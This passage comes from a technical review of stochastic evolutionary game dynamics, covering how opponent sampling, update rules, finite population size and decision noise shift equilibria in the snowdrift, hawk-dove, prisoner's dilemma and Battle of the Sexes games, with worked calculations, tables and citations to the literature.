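5. Halve β at a fixed delay of 10. This doubles the number of adults and juveniles without changing any birth, death or maturation rate per head. Each run needs twice as many steps to cover the same number of lifetimes. If noise and step counting are the whole explanation, the excess over 50% should halve, from about 5.5 to 2.8 points. If many runs had lost their defectors, it should fall much further, for example from 18 points to about 3, because the chance of losing a strategy falls exponentially with population size.

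## When players meet only a few opponents

The models so far leave births, deaths and copying to chance, but they mostly base payoffs on the average over the whole population. In many simulations, each player meets only a few opponents, so its payoff also depends on which opponents it happens to meet. Demographic noise averages out in a large population, but the noise from opponent sampling doesn't shrink as the population grows if each player still meets the same number of opponents. Opponent sampling can therefore move the equilibrium even in an infinite population, in which case the shift belongs in the corrected baseline.

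### When random payoffs average out

Suppose every player in a large population meets k random opponents, and the two players who compare payoffs do not play each other. Under linear pairwise comparison, the probability of copying is linear in the payoff difference, so its average over all possible opponents depends only on the average difference, G(x* − x). Therefore p_up, p_down, the equilibrium and the shift caused by noise are the same for every k. Only the upper limit on selection strength w changes. With b = 3, c = 1 and one game each, a cooperator who met a cooperator earns 2.5 more than a defector who met a defector, so w can be at most 0.4 instead of 0.5.

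If players always copy whoever scored higher after one game, half the population cooperates in every snowdrift game. A cooperator scores b − c/2 or b − c. A defector scores b if it met a cooperator, which is more than either cooperator score, and 0 if it met a defector, which is less than either. The cooperator is therefore ahead with probability 1 − x and behind with probability x, and these are equal at x = 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation falls from 80% to 50% because a defector's small leads now count as much as its large deficits.

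The Fermi rule, with its S-shaped copying probability, lies between these extremes. In the same game, with one interaction per player, the equilibrium is 0.80 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 5. With average payoffs it would be 0.8 at every β. This agrees with Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), who showed in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment* that payoffs from a single game give the same results as average payoffs under weak selection but different fixation probabilities under strong selection.

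In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) let the number of games per player vary at random. According to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), they found that the resulting spread in payoffs makes selection effectively weaker. In a stable mixture, weaker selection increases the shift caused by demographic noise.

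### When competitors also play each other

Hauert and Miękisz, in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, kept the linear rule but let the two competitors play each other in one of their k games. The cooperator then gets S from that game and the defector gets T. Their average payoffs are

cooperator: [(k − 1)π_C + S]/k

defector: [(k − 1)π_D + T]/k.

Setting these equal gives an equilibrium of x* − (T − S)/((k − 1)G). In the snowdrift game, T − S is c and x* is 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c) is the cost-to-benefit ratio. The equilibrium is therefore

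1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1).

With b = 3 and c = 1, r is 0.2. For k = 4, the share of cooperators falls from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 5/3, or about 0.67. At that share, a cooperator and a defector competing with each other both earn 9. The cooperator earns 2 from their game and 7 from its three other games, while the defector earns 3 from their game and 6 from its others.

| Games per player, k | Equilibrium at r = 0.2 | Cooperation disappears above |
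|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | r = 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | r = 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | r = 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.74 | r = 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.78 | r = 0.90 |

This is Schaffer's formula for small populations with k − 1 in place of N − 2, because here too cooperating helps a competitor. If the competitors play only each other, the defector always earns c more than the cooperator, and cooperation disappears in every snowdrift game.

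Hauert and Miękisz simulated 10,000 players with k = 4 and w = 0.01. When all opponents were random, cooperation matched 1 − r. When competitors played each other, cooperation matched the lower formula and disappeared above r = 0.6. Demographic noise can't explain a drop this large. For r = 0.2, k = 4, g = 0.5 and N = 1,000, playing one's competitor lowers cooperation by 0.133, while noise raises it by only 0.002.

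### The right baseline for spatial structure

On a square lattice, players usually compare themselves with the same neighbours they play against, so competitors play each other. Unlike a lattice, the well-mixed population behind the replicator equation has no clusters of cooperators, and its competitors almost never play each other.

Hauert and Miękisz separated these two effects on a lattice of 100 × 100 players with four neighbours each. Spatial structure reduced cooperation below 1 − r when r was large, consistent with Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 result. At every r, however, it raised cooperation above the equilibrium for competitors who play each other. Clustering therefore helps cooperators in this game, but playing against their competitors can hurt them more than clustering helps.

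The update order matters for the same reason. Under death-birth updating, one player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site. On this lattice, these neighbours aren't adjacent to each other, so 1 − r is the appropriate baseline. Under birth-death updating, everyone competes to reproduce, including players who have just played each other, so the lower baseline applies. Spatial structure increased cooperation under both orders when each was compared with its own baseline.

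Random matching is another way to isolate the effect of clustering. Before each update, the program places all players at random on a network where everyone has k neighbours. Players still meet few opponents, including their competitor, but clusters cannot form. In a large population with linear imitation, Hauert and Miękisz found the same equilibrium as in the table, so the difference between random matching and a fixed network shows the effect of clustering. The baseline of 1 − r is still useful for measuring the overall effect of moving from a well-mixed population to a structured one.

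### Always copying the higher score

For finite populations, Hauert and Miękisz replaced linear imitation with a rule under which the player with the higher total payoff always wins the comparison, except for errors with a small probability ε. Players also mutate with probability ε. Hauert and Miękisz then looked for stochastically stable states, which keep a positive long-run probability as ε goes to zero.

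Their theorem for the snowdrift game assumes random matching. If r is above (k − 1)/(k + 1), the all-defector state is stochastically stable. A lone cooperator earns k(b − c), while the defector it competes with earns b from their game. Above the threshold, b exceeds k(b − c), so the cooperator loses unless an error occurs. Escaping the all-defector state therefore takes both a mutation and an error, whereas defectors can take over completely after a single mutation. Below the threshold, mixed states keep a positive probability.

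Hauert and Miękisz also claim that the all-cooperator state is never stochastically stable. This is wrong for k = 4 when r is below 1/4. If two defectors remain and have played each other, a cooperator can outscore one of them without an error. Removing the last defector then takes one error, and leaving the all-cooperator state takes one mutation. Errors and mutations become rare at the same rate, so the probability of the all-cooperator state stays positive, though it is usually small.

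In their simulations with N = 100, k = 4 and ε = 0.001, cooperation fell in steps as r increased, with jumps near 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The steps appear because only the order of the two scores matters. Suppose a cooperator and a defector play each other, and each also meets one other cooperator and two defectors. The cooperator earns (b − c/2) + 3(b − c), the defector earns 2b, and the cooperator wins if r is below 0.4. The threshold is 0.2 if they each meet two other cooperators, and 0.6 if they meet none. Between these values, a small change in r does not alter who wins the most common comparisons, so cooperation hardly changes. When competitors did not have to play each other, the jumps moved to about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

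In the stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 1 each, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns *a*. With k = 4 and random matching, the theorem implies that only the all-stag state is stochastically stable when *a* is below 1/4, and only the all-hare state when *a* is above 1/2. Both states are stochastically stable when *a* is between 1/4 and 1/2, and at N = 100 the population spent equal time in each.

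These theorems can be a poor guide to populations with a small but fixed error rate. If competitors in the stag hunt do not have to play each other, both uniform states are still stochastically stable for a between 1/4 and 1/2, but the simulated population hunted stag almost all the time. The key step towards stag hunting needs a coincidence with probability of order 1/N², compared with 1/N³ for the key step towards hare hunting, and the limit of vanishing errors ignores this difference. Similarly, in the snowdrift game above r = 0.6, the theorem gives all defectors but the simulations gave mixtures. Hauert and Miękisz themselves call the limit "fickle" and doubt its relevance for modelling.

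### Few games between updates

Opponent sampling can also eliminate a mixture of strategies under the Moran rule. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) uses a model in which s random pairs play between reproduction events. Each player's fitness is the total payoff it has earned since the last reproduction event.

The study used a population of 100 and a snowdrift-type game with R = 1, S = 0.2, T = 1.8 and P = 0.01, for which x* is about 0.19. With s = 100, the population stayed near x* for a long time, wherever it started. With s = 10, the mixture had fewer cooperators. With s = 5, no mixture lasted, and the population moved towards all defectors.

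The reason is easiest to see when s = 1. If two cooperators play, only they have a payoff, so a cooperator is certain to reproduce, however small R is. If two defectors play, a defector is certain to reproduce. Payoffs matter only when a cooperator meets a defector, in which case the cooperator reproduces with probability S/(S + T). The expected number of cooperators therefore changes by

x(1 − x)(S − T)/(S + T)

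per update. T is larger than S in every snowdrift game, so defectors increase at every mix. N doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger population doesn't restore the mixture.

With s = 10, at least 80 of the 100 players have no payoff and cannot reproduce, so the results might be due to the tiny effective population. Roca and colleagues tested this by giving every player some background fitness. In the stag hunt, the effect persisted when background fitness and game payoffs contributed about equally, with few games favouring hare hunting. It vanished only when background fitness was at least ten times as important as the game, which made selection almost random. They report similar results for the other games.

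How many games count as few depends on the update rule. Under this Moran rule, a strategy's chance of reproducing depends on the total payoff of everyone who plays it, so luck averages out over all s games. At s = 100, the mixture was close to x* even though each player averaged only two games between updates. Under pairwise comparison, only the payoffs of two individuals matter, so luck averages out over only the k games that each of them plays.

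### Learning from a few observations

Similar sampling effects can arise without a population. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) studies two players who play each other repeatedly. Each player observes a batch of the opponent's moves, works out what each strategy would have earned against them, and adjusts the probability of playing each strategy. Players gradually forget old results. With infinitely large batches, the learning follows a replicator equation with an extra term for memory loss.

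In a prisoner's dilemma with batches of ten moves, single runs fluctuated, but the average of 1,000 runs followed the deterministic path. The spread was inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The curvature argument also predicts a shift in the average, but for one of Galla's settings it is about 0.02 percentage points, too small to see in a plot. Forgetting has a far larger effect, since at the same setting the deterministic equation predicts about 23% cooperation, compared with none at the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

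In rock-paper-scissors, small batches kept players cycling around an equilibrium they would have reached with deterministic learning. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) found similar noisy cycles in matching pennies under a different learning rule.

Small samples can have a stronger effect when players respond with an all-or-nothing choice. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) considers two infinite populations, such as buyers and sellers, that play hawk-dove only against each other. Under the replicator equation and similar dynamics, one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves. In the paper's model, newcomers instead look at a few opponents and adopt the best reply to that sample.

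In one example, a hawk earns 1.25 against a dove and 0 against a hawk, while a dove earns 0.75 against a hawk and 1 against a dove. Suppose nearly all buyers are hawks and nearly all sellers are doves. A new seller who sees one of the rare dove buyers becomes a hawk only if the seller observed no other buyers. A new buyer who sees one rare hawk seller becomes a dove if the sample contains at most four sellers. The rare types spread if the product of these two responses exceeds one.

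| Sample sizes | New hawk sellers per rare dove buyer | New dove buyers per rare hawk seller | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% see one opponent, 25% see two | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 75% see one opponent, 25% see three | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

The division into hawks and doves is stable in the first case but breaks down in the second, where both populations move to about 45% hawks, far from the Nash equilibrium of 25%. Larger samples destabilise the division here because they make a buyer more likely to notice a rare hawk. A single population with the same sample sizes would also settle at 45%, so the effect on the equilibrium share does not depend on having two populations.

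The mixture is not always stable. Arigapudi and colleagues proved that if everyone samples the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, one population always ends up as hawks and the other as doves. In their numerical survey, this happened in 90% of cases, and the exceptions combined small and large samples. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2024) examined newcomers who instead try each strategy a few times and keep the one that gave the higher payoff. In about 40% of cases, the populations reached the mixed state from all or almost all starting points. Simulations of ten cases with 1,000 agents agreed with the results for infinite populations.

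### Hawk-dove in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people playing hawk-dove settle near the predicted equilibrium. They provide little evidence about demographic noise, because nobody is born or dies and the deviations come from how people choose. For *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with ten. A hawk earned 15 against a dove and 0 against a hawk, while a dove earned 3 against a hawk and 9 against a dove. With these payoffs, the replicator equilibrium is two thirds hawks.

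Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The students could switch strategy at any time and saw their own payoffs and their opponents' average choices. In ten periods everyone played everyone else. In the other ten, the students were split into two populations, and each student played only members of the other population. They did not know which arrangement applied.

| At the end of a period | Everyone plays everyone | Two populations |
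|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of hawks | 67% | 50% |
| Observed share of hawks | 69% | 58% |
| Gap between the two halves of the group | 23 points | 60 points |

The 23-point gap is close to the 21 points that Oprea and colleagues expected from chance alone. The 60-point gap shows that the two populations were separating into hawks and doves, but they had not fully separated within two minutes.

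The observed share of hawks, 69%, is closer to the share expected if people chose the best reply than if they copied higher earners. In a group of 12, hawks and doves earn the same when there are nine hawks, because players do not meet themselves, so people who copied higher earners would settle at 75% hawks. With eight hawks, nobody can earn more by switching, so people who chose the best reply would settle at 67%. However, random switching could also have lowered the share among imitators from 75%.

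Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game*, looked for such random switching in data from an experiment with the same payoffs. It had 144 participants in six sessions, with two groups of 12 per session. The experimenters varied how much a player's payoff depended on the other group, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Each treatment lasted 210 seconds, and the analysis used the last 60.

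When the other group's weight was 40% or less, the replicator equation predicted two thirds hawks in both groups, but the average was 58.3%. At a weight of 60%, it predicted a gap of 83 points between the groups, but the average gap was 29 points. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez explain both results by decision noise. In their model, players sometimes choose the worse strategy, more often when the payoffs are close. These mistakes pull the share of hawks towards one half, much as mutation does, and the pull does not weaken as the population grows.

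The direction of both deviations supports this explanation, but a single level of noise does not fit all the data. In the model, a player whose payoff from hawk is higher by Δ chooses hawk with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). The best overall fit, β = 2.51, predicts 64% hawks in the mixed treatments. Matching the observed 58.3% requires β of about 0.45, but with that much noise the two groups would never separate, even if they played only each other. People may therefore choose more carefully than this formula allows when the payoff difference is large and persistent.

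Neither experiment tested opponent sampling, because payoffs depended on the average choice of all opponents. Arigapudi and colleagues propose showing players only what their own opponent did. They predict that for some payoffs, especially those that strongly favour hawks, two populations would then stay mixed instead of separating.

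## Games with more than two strategies or more than one population

With two strategies in one population, the state is a single number, so the population can only move back and forth along a line. With a third strategy or a second population, the state has at least two dimensions. Noise can then select among equilibria that are equivalent under the replicator equation, keep the population cycling around a stable equilibrium, or determine whether a mixture of strategies persists. The average share of each strategy may not show any of these effects.

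### Hawks, doves and players who mix

A population can produce 50% hawk behaviour if half the individuals are hawks and half are doves, or if everyone tosses a coin before each contest. This example uses V = 1 and C = 2, so the equilibrium is one half, and has hawks, doves and coin-tossing "mixed players" compete.

| Doves, hawks, mixed | Dove's payoff | Hawk's payoff | Mixed player's payoff | Population average |
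|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Hawks, doves and mixed players all earn the same whenever hawks and doves are equally common. The replicator equation therefore has a line of equilibria, running from no mixed players to only mixed players. If the population leaves the line, selection quickly brings it back, but only chance moves it along the line.

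This motion is slightly biased toward mixed players, because every chance imbalance between hawks and doves helps them a little. If d is the share of doves minus the share of hawks, mixed players earn d²/4 more than the average, whichever type is more common. Some theorists concluded from this kind of reasoning that mixed players should almost always win in large populations.

Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, studied a series of models, the last of which was a finite hawk-dove population. Selection favoured the mixed strategy, but its chance of taking over stayed below one however large the population was. Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, ran further simulations and found that this chance is generally much lower than earlier work had reported. The chance depended on the population size, the type of competition, and the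 number and distribution of strategies at the start.

In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers explain why a larger population does not make the mixed strategy certain to win. They separate the fast return to the line from the slow motion along it, as Constable and colleagues did for populations of changing size. Their copying rule is linear pairwise comparison with w = 1/4. With m for the share of mixed players, the argument goes as follows:

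1. Random copying adds (1 − m)/N to the variance of d in each generation, and selection shrinks d at rate (1 − m)/16. The average of d² settles at 8/N.
2. Mixed players earn d²/4 more than the average, which is 2/N. With w = 1/4, their share grows by m/(2N) per generation.
3. Random copying also scatters m directly, with a variance of m(1 − m)/N per generation.

Because the bias and the variance both shrink as 1/N, a larger population slows the process but does not change the odds. Stronger selection does not change the odds either, because it makes the imbalances smaller and the gain from each one larger, and these two effects cancel.

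For a population that starts on the line with a share y of doves, Nunn and colleagues give the chance that mixed players take over as

1 − F(y)/F(1/2), with F(y) = 1 − (1 + y)e^(−y).

Starting from equal thirds, F(1/3) is 0.0446 and F(1/2) is 0.0902, so the chance is 0.51. Without selection it would be 1/3.

This value is probably a little too low. Solving directly for the takeover probability with the bias and variance above gives 1 − (1 − m)², which is 5/9, or 0.56, when the population starts in equal thirds. The paper reports that its own formula agrees well with simulations of 2,000 individuals, with 1,000 runs for each starting mix. The standard error for that many runs is 0.016, so more runs from equal thirds would show which value is right. Either way, the takeover probability is well above 1/3, well below 1 and independent of N.

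Self-exclusion puts the mixed strategy at a disadvantage. When players cannot meet themselves, a hawk avoids its worst opponent and gains 0.75/(N − 1), a dove loses 0.25/(N − 1), and a mixed player's payoff does not change. Hawks and doves therefore gain 0.25/(N − 1) on average. At w = 1/4, this gain is small compared with the mixed players' advantage of 2/N, and the mixed strategy's chance from equal thirds falls only from 0.56 to 0.54. At w = 2, the strongest selection the linear rule allows, imbalances are smaller and the mixed players' advantage drops to 0.25/N. The two effects then cancel when mixed players are rare, and the mixed strategy's chance from equal thirds is 0.45.

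This fits Orzack and Hines's conclusion that finite population size has effects both for and against the mixed strategy, and that neither can be said to predominate because both are of the same order in N. They also found that selection on strategies can become stronger as the population shrinks, just as the mixed players' advantage here, 2/N, grows as N falls.

The fixation probability, measured against the starting share, is the right quantity to compare with the replicator equation. The share of hawk behaviour would not show the effect, because it stays close to one half whichever side wins.

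#### What happens after one side wins

Starting from equal thirds of hawks, doves and mixed players, the contest lasts about N generations on average. If the mixed players die out, the remaining hawks and doves form a two-strategy mixture with a barrier exponent of N/16 on each side. For N = 2,000 the exponent is 125, so the mixture is effectively permanent unless a mutant arrives.

A single mixed mutant in such a population takes over with probability about 2/N, twice the neutral value. If hawks and doves together make up 10% of a very large population of mixed players, they displace the mixed players with a probability of only about 1%. With occasional mutation among just these three types, the mixed strategy should therefore predominate in the long run, as Nunn and colleagues also conclude.

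The outcome is less predictable when mutants can play hawk with any probability. If all residents play hawk less than half the time, a mutant closer to one half earns more, and this advantage grows relative to noise as N increases. The population ends up within about 1/√N of the equilibrium strategy. But if some residents are pure hawks, the population can already play hawk half the time on average. Every strategy then earns the same, and a mutant closer to one half has only a weak advantage from chance imbalances. This advantage does not grow relative to noise in larger populations, so very different strategies can coexist for a long time.

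This analysis requires the wait between mutants to be much longer than N generations, but shorter than the exponentially long time that a two-strategy mixture lasts. Adaptive dynamics, a standard theory of evolution by small mutations, assumes instead that one strategy replaces all others before the next mutant appears. Nunn and colleagues point out that this assumption fails here, because when two strategies lie on opposite sides of the equilibrium, neither replaces the other in any realistic time.

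### Cycles around a stable equilibrium

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for several rounds and can react to each other's moves. In 2005, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak simulated populations playing this game and saw them cycle between cooperation and defection. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010) showed in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* that such cycles can occur even where the deterministic equations predict they die out.

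Each player always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A game lasts ten rounds, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0.1, T = 5 and P = 1 in each round. Tit-for-tat players also have their payoff reduced, here by 0.8 per game, for remembering the last move.

| Payoff to | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
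|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.2 |

Defectors can invade a population of cooperators. In a population of only defectors and tit-for-tat players, the tit-for-tat players do better once they make up about a tenth of the total. Cooperators avoid the memory cost, so they can then invade the tit-for-tat players, which lets defectors invade again.

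In the deterministic equations, the mutation rate determines whether the cycle dies out. Bladon and colleagues let offspring switch to each of the other two strategies with the same probability. The equilibrium at which all three strategies are common is unstable when this probability is below 0.16% and is the only stable state when it is above 0.5%. Solving their equations for a probability of 1%, under the Moran rule with w = 1, gives an equilibrium of 32% cooperators, 14% defectors and 54% tit-for-tat players.

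A displaced population spirals back to this equilibrium. Each turn takes about 126 generations and is about an eighth as large as the one before. In an infinite population the cycles soon become too small to see, but in a finite population random births and deaths keep displacing the mix of strategies and restarting the spiral.

#### Why noise produces a regular rhythm

The effect is a form of resonance. A pendulum given many small random pushes swings mainly at its natural frequency, because pushes that match its rhythm add up while the others largely cancel. The population responds the same way to demographic noise, which contains all frequencies in equal strength.

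A power spectrum measures this by splitting a fluctuation into frequencies and giving the strength of each. Suppose that displacements decay at rate k while turning at frequency Ω, in radians per generation. In the linear noise approximation, the spectrum at frequency ω is a smooth numerator divided by

(k² + Ω² − ω²)² + 4k²ω².

If k is much smaller than Ω, this denominator has a deep minimum near ω = Ω, so the spectrum has a sharp peak there. In the example, k is about 0.016 and Ω is about 0.050. Bladon and colleagues found the peak at about 0.05, in the theory and in roughly 10,000 simulations of 12,000 players.

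A two-strategy population of fixed size cannot resonate under the Moran or pairwise comparison rules. Near x*, deviations decay at rate k without oscillating, so their spectrum is proportional to 1/(k² + ω²), which is highest at zero frequency. The product formula leads to the same conclusion because it is derived from a balance between steps up and steps down, which rules out circulation.

The cycles shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the population grows. With 12,000 players, the share of defectors averages 14%, and the linear approximation gives it a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. With 1,000 players, the approximation gives almost 10 points. Defectors would then nearly disappear in some cycles, so the approximation is no longer reliable.

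Slower decay makes the cycles larger. Bladon and colleagues write that, for some parameters, the cycles can be about as large as the strategies' shares in populations of up to about 10,000. This happens near the mutation rate at which the equilibrium becomes unstable (a Hopf bifurcation), where k approaches zero and the linear theory predicts cycles of unlimited size.

#### Comparing update rules and observing cycles

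Bladon and colleagues also compared four update rules at the same memory cost and a mutation probability of 5%. The Fermi rule gave faster and larger cycles than the Moran rule, a linear version of the Moran rule, and linear pairwise comparison. They attribute the larger size to the Fermi rule being closest to the bifurcation. But the linear pairwise rule divides payoff differences by their largest possible value, about 21 in this game, and the Fermi rule does not. For small differences, this makes selection about ten times as strong under the Fermi rule as under the linear pairwise rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule's shape.

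They found similar cycles when players sometimes make mistakes and a fourth strategy is available: win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move that brought a good payoff and changes one that did not. For some parameters, defectors are the most common type at the equilibrium, but win-stay lose-shift can be more common for long periods. Anyone who observed the population only during such a period could wrongly conclude that cooperation would last.

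Averaging many runs hides the cycles, because the runs are at different points of the cycle and cancel out. Averaging their power spectra avoids this. Each run's spectrum is the squared magnitude of its Fourier transform, taken after subtracting the run's mean. Repeating the calculation for several population sizes also separates noise-driven cycles, whose amplitude shrinks as 1/√N, from deterministic ones, whose amplitude stays the same.

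### A critical population size

In the Battle of the Sexes, N males and N females play only against the other sex. Let x be the share of males and y the share of females who play the first of their two strategies. A male gains 1 if his strategy matches his partner's and loses 1 if it does not. For females the signs are reversed. Males therefore keep shifting toward the strategy more common among females, while females keep shifting away from the one more common among males. The only mixed equilibrium is x = y = 1/2.

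Under the replicator equation, the shares circle this equilibrium forever, neither approaching it nor moving away. The quantity

H = −x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

stays constant along each orbit. It is −1/16 at the equilibrium and rises to zero at the edges, where one sex has lost a strategy, so it serves as a measure of distance. Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, calculated how much H changes on average in one update, giving equal weight to every possible mix. A positive value means that the population tends to move outwards.

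Under linear pairwise comparison, the average is 1/(18N²), with or without selection. Selection only moves the population around its orbit, while noise pushes it outwards. At this rate, one sex loses a strategy after on the order of N generations. The Fermi rule and any other rule in which copying depends smoothly on the difference between two payoffs give the same average. The deterministic orbits are closed under all of these rules, which explains why Traulsen and colleagues found an outward spiral under pairwise comparison at every population size.

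The Moran rule adds an inward pull because it divides by average fitness. When males do well on average, females do badly, since one sex's gain is the other's loss. The male shares are then moving away from one half while the female shares move back towards it. Dividing by the females' lower average fitness makes their shares change faster, so the net movement is inwards. The same happens with the roles reversed when females do well.

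For weak selection, Claussen finds an average change of

1/(18N²) − w²/(450N).

The outward push falls faster with N than the inward pull, and the two are equal at N = 25/w². This formula also approximates 1 − w as 1, which makes a noticeable difference even at moderate selection strengths. The full expression in the same paper gives lower critical population sizes.

| Selection strength w | Critical size from 25/w² | Critical size from the full expression |
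|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | about 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | about 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 625 | about 400 |

Claussen also tested a linear version of the Moran rule, which compares each payoff with the population average but does not divide by it, and the inward pull disappeared. A critical size therefore requires both a comparison with the average and a nonlinear dependence on it. Replacing the Moran rule with its linear approximation, a common step under weak selection, removes the effect.

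The critical size is not a sharp boundary. Claussen notes that it could be defined in many ways, and its value depends on weighting all mixes equally. H is at its minimum at the equilibrium, so any random step from there moves a population of any size outwards. The inward pull is very weak near the equilibrium and strengthens steeply with distance. A population above the critical size therefore keeps circling at a distance where the inward pull balances the outward effect of the random steps.

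The swings around the equilibrium shrink only as N^(−1/4), instead of the usual N^(−1/2), so the population must be 10,000 times as large to make them ten times smaller. With selection strength w = 0.1 and 10,000 individuals of each sex, several times the critical size, a rough calculation still gives swings of more than 20 percentage points on either side of one half. Stronger selection reduces the swings. At w = 0.5, Claussen's simulated population of 10,000 spiralled inwards, while a population of 50 soon lost a strategy.

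The average shares in this game don't show whether the population is moving inwards or outwards, because by symmetry they are one half either way. The quantity to compare with the deterministic equations is the average change in H, which is zero under the replicator equation and negative under the adjusted version that belongs to the Moran rule. To reproduce the critical size, a simulation has to start from mixes spread evenly over the whole range. A single long run gives extra weight to the mixes the population visits most, and can put the reversal at a different size.
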